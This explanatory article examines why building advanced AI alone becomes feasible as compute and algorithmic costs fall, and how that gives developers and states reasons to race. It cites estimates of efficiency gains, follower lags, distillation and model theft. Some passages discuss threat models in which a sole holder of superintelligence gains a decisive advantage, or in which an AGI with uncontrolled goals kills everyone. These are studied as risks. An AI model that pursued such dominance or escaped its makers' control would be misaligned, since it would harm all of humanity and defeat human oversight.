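# Why unilateral AI development becomes feasible over time, and how this pushes competitors to build first

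## What does it mean to be able to build advanced AI alone?

Unilateral AI development means building an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system without the consent or help of other states or companies. In 2026 very few organisations have the money and equipment to build frontier systems, the most capable in existence. But the cost of building AI of any given ability falls from year to year, so others will later be able to build what only one or two parties can build now. A party that expects this has a reason to build before its rivals can, even if it would prefer that everyone waited.

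This reasoning matters most for AI systems far more capable than today's. A number of researchers expect AI to eventually surpass the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work, a level known as superintelligence. Some of them think the sole holder of such a system could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose terms on all rivals. If they are right, it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first and how many parties are able to build it.

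### What a frontier model takes

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions. A computer sets their adjustable numbers, called parameters, by processing enormous quantities of data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"), and adds the skilled people who produce and combine them. Analysts often measure compute by counting arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 5×10^26 operations, and newer models have very likely used more.

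Compute on this scale comes from thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and about $0.9 billion a year to operate. A few sites have reached that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing hardware at New Carlisle, an Amazon site that serves the AI company Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

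Electricity is still a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% of the cost to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. Getting so much power to one place is the hard part. Much of the data comes from the internet, and people produce some of it to order by demonstrating tasks or grading a model's answers. Talent sometimes matters more than equipment. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, whose inventors had roughly the same data and compute as earlier researchers.

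Training, the stage in which a model acquires its abilities, is the most compute-intensive part of development. Running the finished model (inference) takes far less compute per copy, but the owner can run many copies at once and pays for each. Training and inference both affect who counts as able to build advanced AI. A party that obtains the trained parameters, by theft or because the developer published them as an open-weight model, can skip training and needs only enough chips to run the model. If two parties have equally good models, the one that can run a hundred times as many copies has a large advantage.

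The training run that produces the released model is also only the last stage of a longer research process. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that roughly a tenth of this went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. They made the same calculation for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

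If most of the money goes to finding out what works, a follower that learns this from the leader could avoid much of that spending. Denain and Wu raise this possibility but do not think their figures establish it. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are a very small sample.

Epoch AI counts five organisations at the frontier of compute in late 2025. OpenAI may have held a narrow lead over Google DeepMind, Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI was probably fifth. The estimate for Meta is too rough to rank it exactly. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Chinese developers have far fewer resources. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus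 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee. One site is a poor proxy for a country, but there is also a large gap in revenue. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

None of the five leading developers is self-sufficient. A few firms dominate AI chip design, chip fabrication and the lithography machines used in fabrication. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes chips the easiest input to withhold, because a seller can refuse to deliver hardware, whereas anyone with access to data, algorithms and trained models can copy them. "Alone" therefore has to mean being able to train a model without anyone else's consent, even if other firms made the chips. A developer can do this if it already owns the chips it needs, but otherwise it has to find a willing seller.

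### Two senses of "feasible"

When people say that a party can build advanced AI alone, they may mean that it has the chips, electricity, people, data and money to do so. Or they may mean that nobody else is both able and willing to stop it.

Suppose a country owns a data centre with a tenth of the compute needed to train a certain model, and researchers abroad publish a method that cuts the requirement tenfold. The country now has the means to train the model, but its neighbours are as able and willing to stop it as before. Now suppose instead that the data centre was always big enough, but the country held back because a stronger neighbour threatened to bomb it. If the neighbour withdraws the threat, the country is free to train the model, even though its compute hasn't changed.

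Even a company with everything it needs to build superintelligence might not be able to build it alone, because its own government could intervene. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, thought powerful militaries were unlikely to let private AI research proceed indefinitely, and expected the US military to eventually confiscate the work of a firm such as Google or Facebook.

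Falling costs directly give more parties the means to build advanced AI. They affect a party's freedom to build it without being stopped only indirectly, mainly because a project that needs fewer chips is easier to hide. Success can also increase that freedom afterwards. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), in an early analysis of AI arms races, pointed out that a state that secretly broke a treaty might become strong enough to withstand the resulting sanctions. The number of parties that could afford to build a system is therefore an upper limit on how many might do it, and the number free to do so may be much smaller.

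### The argument in four steps

The case for building first runs as follows. Each step is open to a different kind of evidence.

1. The cost of building AI of a given ability falls. Measurements of the compute that successive models need to reach the same test score bear on this directly, as do chip prices.
2. So more parties become able to build it. The relevant evidence is how long followers have taken to match leading models, and how nuclear and biological weapons spread once they became easier to make.
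3. So a party that waits risks coming second. How serious that is depends on how long leads last and what a leader can do with one.
4. So each party has a reason to build first. Formal models of races show when this follows and when it does not, and the conduct of companies and governments shows whether anyone acts on it.

Rising spending on frontier development is consistent with the first step, because the leaders are spending more to buy greater ability while the price of any fixed ability falls. The 2024 Epoch AI study projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organisations. As AI gets cheaper, more parties can build a system of a given ability (the access effect), and every party, including the leader, can build a more capable system for the same money (the performance effect).

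The second step therefore requires a condition that its proponents often leave unstated, which is that some fixed level of ability matters in itself, such as the level at which AI could take over AI research or help destroy a city. If such a threshold exists, falling costs will bring more and more parties up to it. If what matters is being ahead of everyone else, the argument is much weaker, because the leader also benefits from cheaper methods and the number of serious contenders may even shrink.

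The fourth step follows from the third only if coming second is worse than the dangers of hurrying, and hurrying improves a party's chance of coming first. Preemption, which means acting first because one expects a rival to act if one waits, depends on both conditions.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the most general version of the premise, the "technological completion conjecture", in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". His reasoning is similar to the argument from falling costs. Even a line of research that everyone neglects becomes easier as instruments and general understanding improve, until a tiny effort is enough to finish it.

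Bostrom says the conjecture is not a tautology and describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or some capability might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, even though the rest of science continues. A permanent and effective ban on the only route to superintelligence would be an example of the second. The conjecture also leaves out most of what a race requires, including when a capability will arrive and how many parties will have it. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. The conjecture supports the view that somebody will eventually be able to build superintelligence, but not that a particular rival will do so soon.

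*Arms control and intelligence explosions*, a 2009 conference paper by Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong (Shulman 2009), discusses rivalry between states, as other writers had before. According to its abstract, several authors had called for regulation to slow AI development, and others had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, sometimes citing failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The abstract attributes this reply to other people, though later writers could easily mistake it for the paper's own thesis. The paper's stated purpose is to set out what distinguishes AI from the nuclear case.

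Shulman and Armstrong went further in their 2011 follow-up, which considered an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems able to do AI research design their own successors and progress speeds up enormously. A state with sole access to such systems for a few months or years could end up many technological generations ahead of its rivals. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs between three and eight years apart. Shulman and Armstrong argued that if AI sped up research enough, gaps like those would let the leader secure its monopoly. This is the strongest support in the early texts for the third step, and it depends entirely on how much AI speeds up research.

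They did not conclude that states should race. An accident with such a system would threaten everybody, while the benefits of being first would go to one party, so each competitor has reason to take more risk than is good for the group. States would therefore gain more from an agreement on AI than they had from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to reach one. This was partly, in their view, because AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware, with nothing as conspicuous as a uranium plant. That no longer describes frontier systems well, since their hardware now draws more power than San Diego, but it may still hold for systems that have become cheap.

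The fourth step also came up in a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, which the philosopher David Chalmers described in a 2010 footnote that Tomasik quotes. When asked whether the American military might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its dangers, the cadets and staff agreed that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. This is only one anecdote, but it shows people with no stake in an AI company reasoning the same way.

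Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, made the argument most bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Yudkowsky holds that people cannot simply decide not to build it, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Over time, he argues, increasingly weak actors with a shrinking share of the world's compute become able to build it. Even if all the powerful actors held back together, he thinks this would only be delayed, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. Bostrom's conjecture has a similar exception, but it requires science and technology in general to stop.

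Yudkowsky accepts the first two steps but draws a different conclusion. *AGI Ruin* calls building AGI with present methods "the suicidal thing". He argues that a system whose goals its makers have failed to control would kill everyone, whoever built it, so there is nothing to gain from building it first. The time limit instead sets a deadline for learning to control AGI. Whoever succeeds must then use the system to prevent everyone else from building an uncontrolled one, while few others have AGI. A cautious party therefore still has a reason to be early, but only if it can build and use AGI safely.

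Yudkowsky also claims that two years after the leading actor can build AI capable of destroying the world, five other actors will be able to. *AGI Ruin* does not derive either figure. Both depend on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls and how quickly the leader's methods spread to others.

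## Why does a given level of AI get cheaper to build?

Matching any earlier model gets cheaper every year, even as the most capable models get more expensive. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. But in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to have matched GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the cost. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects these figures and reports an even larger drop in image recognition. The cost of training a program to label the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

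Frontier costs rise because developers train each new model with far more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. MIT researcher Neil Thompson uses a figure of 3.6 times a year for the historical growth in the cost of a big model. Compute has grown faster than cost because a dollar buys more compute each year, and the gap between the two rates is about what cheaper chips would produce.

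### Cheaper chips and better methods

Pilz and colleagues trace the falling cost of a given level of AI ability to two causes. One is hardware price performance, the number of arithmetic operations a dollar buys. For chips used in AI, it doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or roughly 40% a year. Denser transistors account for part of this. Chips specialised for AI, which work with shorter and less precise numbers, improved it by up to a further factor of ten. The measurements stop in 2021, so applying the rate to 2026 means extrapolating across a boom in demand for AI chips.

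The other cause is algorithmic progress, which reduces the number of operations needed to reach a given ability. The term here includes better training data as well as better algorithms. In image recognition, the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The most widely used estimate for language models comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of nearly three each year.

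The effects of the two causes multiply. If methods improve threefold in a year and chips improve by a factor of 1.4, the cost of a given ability falls to less than a quarter of what it was.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues put this into a simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars in compute. Hardware price performance, written f_h, converts the money into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance *p*. Together they give

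p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i),

where f_c is "compute efficiency", the performance that a given investment buys. Chips and methods both improve, so f_c(i) rises over time for every value of *i*.

On a graph of performance against investment, this moves the whole curve up and to the left. The leftward shift is the access effect and the upward shift is the performance effect. Both describe the same change in the curve, so one cannot happen without the other.

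Pilz and colleagues then follow three parties over time: a company that spends heavily on compute, a medium-sized company, and an individual. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level, which nobody can reach at the start. As compute efficiency improves, the heavy spender reaches that level first, followed by the medium-sized company and eventually the individual. By then the heavy spender has moved on to much higher performance. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors discover new capabilities first and can keep their lead even as older capabilities spread.

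The example assumes that each party's spending stays constant, that all parties benefit equally from better chips and methods, and that each can use only models it has trained itself. Dropping the first two assumptions mostly helps the leader. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and most of the increase came from the largest spenders. Leaders are also more secretive about their methods than they used to be. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. Several large companies have designed their own chips, which they can probably use more cheaply than their customers can. Dropping the third assumption helps followers, who may be able to use an open-weight or stolen model instead of training their own.

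A leader can also run out of room to improve. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth very little, and anyone can now match the best. Where performance has a ceiling like this, the access effect continues while the performance effect fades, and followers catch up. The leader may still keep its customers if switching is inconvenient. In competitive uses such as financial trading, however, a very small advantage can be worth a great deal.

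The effect of falling costs on a leader therefore depends on what it wants from its lead. A company that wants to sell the best coding assistant has little to fear from a rival that reaches last year's standard for a hundredth of the price, at least among customers who want the best. But a government worried about AI that can help design a pandemic pathogen has more to fear with each new developer that reaches that capability, because each one might use it. The pathogen would be just as deadly even if someone else had a better model. The same is true of AI powerful enough to threaten other states, unless whoever builds it first can stop the rest.

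A better model may also help with defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their models to find security flaws in software before others exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Being years ahead may not keep a leader safe in such a field.

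*How powerful AI gets cheap* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "nonproliferation window" for the time between a dangerous ability first becoming achievable and its becoming cheap. The essay compares AI with cryptography. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000 apiece for its codebreaking machines, about $1 million in today's money, and for three decades after the war governments had a near-monopoly on serious work in the field. Academic researchers published strong methods of encryption in the late 1970s, but the window stayed open for more than ten years because the hardware needed to use them was still too expensive for ordinary people. Home computers became powerful enough in the early 1990s, and by the end of that decade government control had collapsed.

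Strong encryption mostly protects people, so the essay counts its spread as a good outcome. If breaking codes had become cheap instead, it would have been a disaster.

### How fast do the methods improve?

Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, in large part because the studies measure different things. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, found estimates ranging from a factor of about 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The author's best guess for all training compute is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

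Estimates near 3 times a year are the most common. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, lists three. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for pretraining halves every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 times a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is an insider's guess and the other two measure different things. *The Price of Progress* started from what users pay to run models that achieve a given benchmark score. To isolate the improvement in methods, it used only open models, whose prices competition should keep close to cost, and divided out the falling price of hardware.

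Raw prices fall much faster than that. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk by Ben Cottier, estimates that the price of running a model at fixed performance falls 9- to 900-fold per year, depending on the level of performance. But a price per word is a poor guide to the cost of a task if newer models write many more words to complete it, and prices also reflect profit margins. These prices also don't measure what a rival would have to spend on training.

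The pretraining estimate has its own weaknesses. It comes from fitting a statistical model to published results, and the fit incorrectly assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. Pretraining studies also leave out the large share of recent improvement that came from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason at length, write code and follow instructions.

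The most relevant quantity for a follower is catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. One can estimate this rate by plotting, for each score, the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measuring the slope of the line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method to check its main results and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median around 10. The paper describes the method as "quite unreliable" because there were so few models to work with.

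The estimate of 60 times a year comes from a similar exercise on models released between March 2023 and September 2025, scored on an index of ten benchmarks. The weighted average across score levels was 57 times a year, but the median was 16. The same data therefore support a much lower figure about as well as they support 60, the highest figure in the dispute.

One reason the average is so high is that each line begins with the first model to reach the score, even if its training used far more compute than necessary. In February 2025 Grok 3 became the first model in the data to score above 45. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later, with what seems to have been far less compute. Methods had not improved that much in a week. Grok 3's developer had probably made up for weaker methods by using more chips, so the line for that score starts too high and falls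 too steeply. It implies that the compute needed falls about 30,000-fold a year. Without Grok 3 the figure is still around 3,000-fold, but half a dozen models released within seven months are too little data for a reliable estimate.

Inefficient starting points inflate the average, but they don't explain why the median is five times the usual pretraining figure. A critic suggested that two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, accounted for the whole result. When the analyst removed both, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim.

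Part of the remaining gap is real, because catch-up estimates include gains from post-training and from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities for 3% of its training compute. Followers benefit from such reductions in compute, but only if they have access to the stronger model.

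Other parts of the gap are artefacts. Developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, which makes them look better than they are. Newer models also use more compute for reasoning when they run, which shifts compute from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall around 40-fold in a year. But the newer model was more expensive to run because it wrote much more for each question.

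The analyst and the critic ended up closer than their starting figures suggest. When effectively asked to predict how much less compute it would take to reach a particular score a year later, the analyst said about 20 times less and the critic about 13. Both thought a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up progress. On this evidence, 10 times a year is a reasonable central estimate, though it is hard to rule out anything from 3 to 30.

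Most of the gain may come from better training data rather than from algorithms in the ordinary sense. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute required by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two effects multiply, the compute required fell by a factor of about 44 over six years, or slightly less than 2 a year. The training runs were small, at most 10^19 operations, and left out post-training. But the recipes and data were all public, so any follower could have had the same gains.

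### Do small developers gain as much as large ones?

The models in Patel and Han's experiment were tiny compared with frontier models, and the size of a training run may affect how much compute a new method saves. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design change might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. It would then save a developer three quarters of the compute needed to reproduce the larger model, but less than a tenth of the compute for the smaller one.

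Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such effects in the history of language models. They started from the estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same error. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold improvement. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, such as better data, the total was only about 76-fold.

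They found a likely explanation for the shortfall when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older network design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. If the advantage kept growing with scale up to the amounts of training compute used in 2023, the switch to early Transformers alone would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, the total reduction was a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year.

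At around 10^16 operations, a very small run by modern standards, the same calculation gives only about a 20-fold gain in a decade, less than cheaper chips would have provided over the same time. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets much more than those with small ones.

If this is right, the access effect is weaker for small developers than an average rate suggests. A large company or rich country a few years behind the leader would still get most of the benefit, because it also trains at large scale, while a university group or terrorist cell would get much less. The cost of building a given ability should also fall more slowly the lower it gets, because new methods save less when less compute is used.

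The evidence for all this is thin. The largest models in the experiments had under 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI's newsletter describes the reasoning as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. The newsletter also notes that models have recently improved a good deal without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that work only at scale.

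### From a billion dollars to ten million

Suppose the compute needed to train a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion today, so only a few companies and governments can afford it. Many more could afford it at $10 million. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, this 100-fold drop takes log(100)/log(*r*) years. The table shows how long this takes at several of the rates above, first with better methods alone and then with chip price performance also doubling every two years.

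| Algorithmic progress per year | Years to $10 million, methods alone | Years with cheaper chips as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Better chips alone would take about 13 years to lower the cost this much. They matter most if methods improve slowly, and hardly at all if methods become 60 times more efficient each year. At that rate a government would have one year to prepare, compared with four if methods become 3 times more efficient each year.

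The example covers only compute. Research staff are a large part of the cost of a frontier model, and their salaries do not halve every few months. A follower also has to learn the better methods before it can use them. A rate that includes distillation applies only if the follower can get a stronger model's outputs.

Suppose the leader's training compute keeps growing fivefold a year while methods improve threefold. By the time the old ability costs $10 million, after a little over four years, the leader is training with about 850 times as many operations, and each operation achieves 100 times as much. Its newest training run is then equivalent to about 85,000 of the original ones. Despite this lead, anyone who can afford the $10 million can still build a model with the original ability.

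Over longer periods, projections depend so much on the assumed rate that they mean little. *How powerful AI gets cheap* considers an AI that matches human scientists, using an earlier estimate that training one might take 10^35 operations. It assumes that a dollar buys three times as much effective compute each year and concludes that the cost will probably fall to a few million dollars by the end of the 2030s. That conclusion is inconsistent with its assumptions. Fourteen years of tripling would reduce 10^35 operations to the equivalent of about 2×10^28 in 2025, which is roughly 40 times what it took to train Grok 4 and beyond any company in 2025. If a dollar instead bought ten times as much each year, the requirement would fall to about 10^21 operations, roughly a three-hundredth of what GPT-3 needed, and a small laboratory could pay for it.

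### What could slow the decline, or speed it up

None of these rates can continue forever. The same essay assumes that hardware will stop improving after a total gain of about 250 times, as chip components approach the size of atoms, and that algorithms will stop after about 10,000 times. These limits are guesses, but algorithms that improved tenfold a year would reach their limit in four years, so a very fast rate may not last long enough to matter for an ability that is still far out of reach.

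Data could run short sooner. Pilz and colleagues cite a forecast that developers might exhaust the supply of high-quality text by 2026. Developers have responded by filtering their data more carefully and generating some of it with AI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data and related costs. Followers may find this data harder to copy than a published algorithm. If recent gains depend on expensive private data, a follower has to buy its own, steal the leader's or train on the leader's outputs.

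A chip shortage would keep prices up even while chips improved. It might also slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits appear only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment, so researchers without enough compute might not discover it. By their account, energy constraints or regulation could also slow algorithmic progress by limiting compute.

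AI itself is the most likely source of acceleration. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI had sped up research at Anthropic by October 2026. In *Updates from METR report*, a commentary on the results, Davidson (2026) estimates that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research, and that a shortage of compute for experiments has not cancelled the gain. Thomas Kwa, in one of METR's *Notes*, reached a similar figure from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that this plausibly makes each researcher more than twice as productive. Davidson thinks compute could still become the bottleneck as AI takes over more of the work.

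Some data from OpenAI may show the acceleration directly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a record of how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the previous four years. The figures combine the effects of better methods and larger training runs, so they do not show that the cost of a given ability is falling seven times as fast. A forum user called gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026): OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Jared Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this kind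 of measurement also misses everything a model learns in the later reinforcement learning stage, when it practises tasks such as coding and solving science problems.

Faster research at a leading company does not immediately make AI cheaper for anyone else to build. Pilz and colleagues raise the possibility that leaders will use their own models as automated researchers and keep the resulting efficiency gains. Anthropic's behaviour is consistent with this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". While such methods stay secret, only the leader gets the performance effect, and the access effect is delayed until rivals copy the methods or develop them independently.

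## How quickly can rivals catch up with the leader?

In 2026, followers took between six weeks and ten months to match the leading US models, depending on who measured the gap and how. The closest followers are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which publish most of their models for anyone to download. They have far less compute than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

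A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can keep up only by getting more out of each operation than the leader does. A new method that helps both equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

### Research, hiring and copied methods

A follower's own discoveries can take it past the leader, at least until the leader copies them. A shortage of compute may encourage followers to find methods that use less of it. DeepSeek, for example, devised a way to reduce the memory a model uses while it runs, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A leader loses more when a risky design fails, because its training runs are many times larger.

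Even so, Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably find new methods faster. Testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and some methods save more compute in larger training runs. OpenAI and Google introduced both modern language models built on the Transformer and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A follower that hires someone from the leader gains what that person knew when they left. It can get further than that only if the new employee invents something. Leaders can usually pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there. Some people leave the leaders for smaller companies, such as Mistral AI in France, but the leaders also recruit from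 their rivals and from universities.

A follower that copies the leader's methods can at best draw level. Copying can work quickly even when the leader reveals little, partly because other researchers know that the result can be achieved. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4×10^24 operations to train. Its estimate for o1 is ten times higher, though it calls that a speculative guess.

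Both examples also show why followers who copy the leader still lag behind. They had to work out which method the leader had used, then train their own models. If the training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Leaders can also copy followers, more easily if the followers publish their work.

### Learning from the leader's model, or taking it

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, probably helps followers most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from its exchanges with Claude, whereas developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

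How much compute a developer saves by training on a stronger model's outputs depends on the skill. After training on R1's outputs, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's own 97%. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science where guessing would give about 25%, it scored 34% against R1's 71.5%. A version with 32 billion parameters came much closer to R1 on both tests. Mathematical technique seems to fit into a small model far more easily than broad knowledge does.

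Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer manage with several times less compute across a wide range of abilities. The evidence for this is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini in only 56% of head-to-head comparisons, but GPT-5-mini does considerably worse on some benchmarks.

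Distillation can bring a model close to its teacher's performance, but it can't transfer capabilities the teacher lacks. Followers also need to run their own large-scale reinforcement learning to produce good reasoning models. And a leader can prevent rivals from distilling its best model by keeping that model internal.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, looks for when large-scale distillation might have begun. On one popular index, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. Large-scale distillation would explain this, but so would the usual advantage of following a leader, or training aimed at the kinds of tasks in the index.

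A follower that downloads an open-weight model reaches that model's level, which is usually some months behind the frontier, but needs research and compute to progress further. Running such a model still takes substantial hardware. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives that model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips. A university or a criminal group could rent that many chips, though neither could afford to train the model.

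This route works only as long as someone with a good model chooses to publish it. Alibaba has recently leaned towards keeping its models closed, and Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open models, has wavered. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a major US developer returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that Washington debated a ban but decided against it.

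A rival could catch up by stealing a model that the leader has not released. It would match the leader at first, but would fall behind again as the leader improved unless it had the researchers and chips to build on the stolen model. Stolen training code and data would be useful for longer because they would also help the rival develop its next model.

### Chips, and what a tenfold shortage costs

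A follower can overtake the leader by acquiring more chips, because the leader's supply doesn't limit its own. Chinese developers have trouble getting enough chips because US export controls restrict which AI chips they can buy and domestic chip production is behind. Some companies smuggle chips in or rent computing time through cloud services. A company with a tenth of the leaders' compute would have to increase its supply tenfold to catch up this way, even if the leaders added none.

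Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't make up for such a large shortage through efficiency. It argues that their own research gives them no advantage over the leaders, that copying helps both sides, and that distillation shrinks the gap several-fold but doesn't close it. It does not rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models that would change this. The argument is about who can compete at the frontier, so followers could still stay a steady few months behind. The length of that lag may be all that matters to a party worried about a dangerous ability spreading.

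### How far behind are the followers?

Analysts usually measure a follower's lag by how long ago a leading model first scored as high as the follower's best model. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks by estimating how difficult each one is and how capable each model is. In October 2025, it found that open-weight models were three months behind the best models on average, or about 7 points. For the first five months of 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points (roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5). The change is too small to establish a trend, because each model's score is uncertain by several points.

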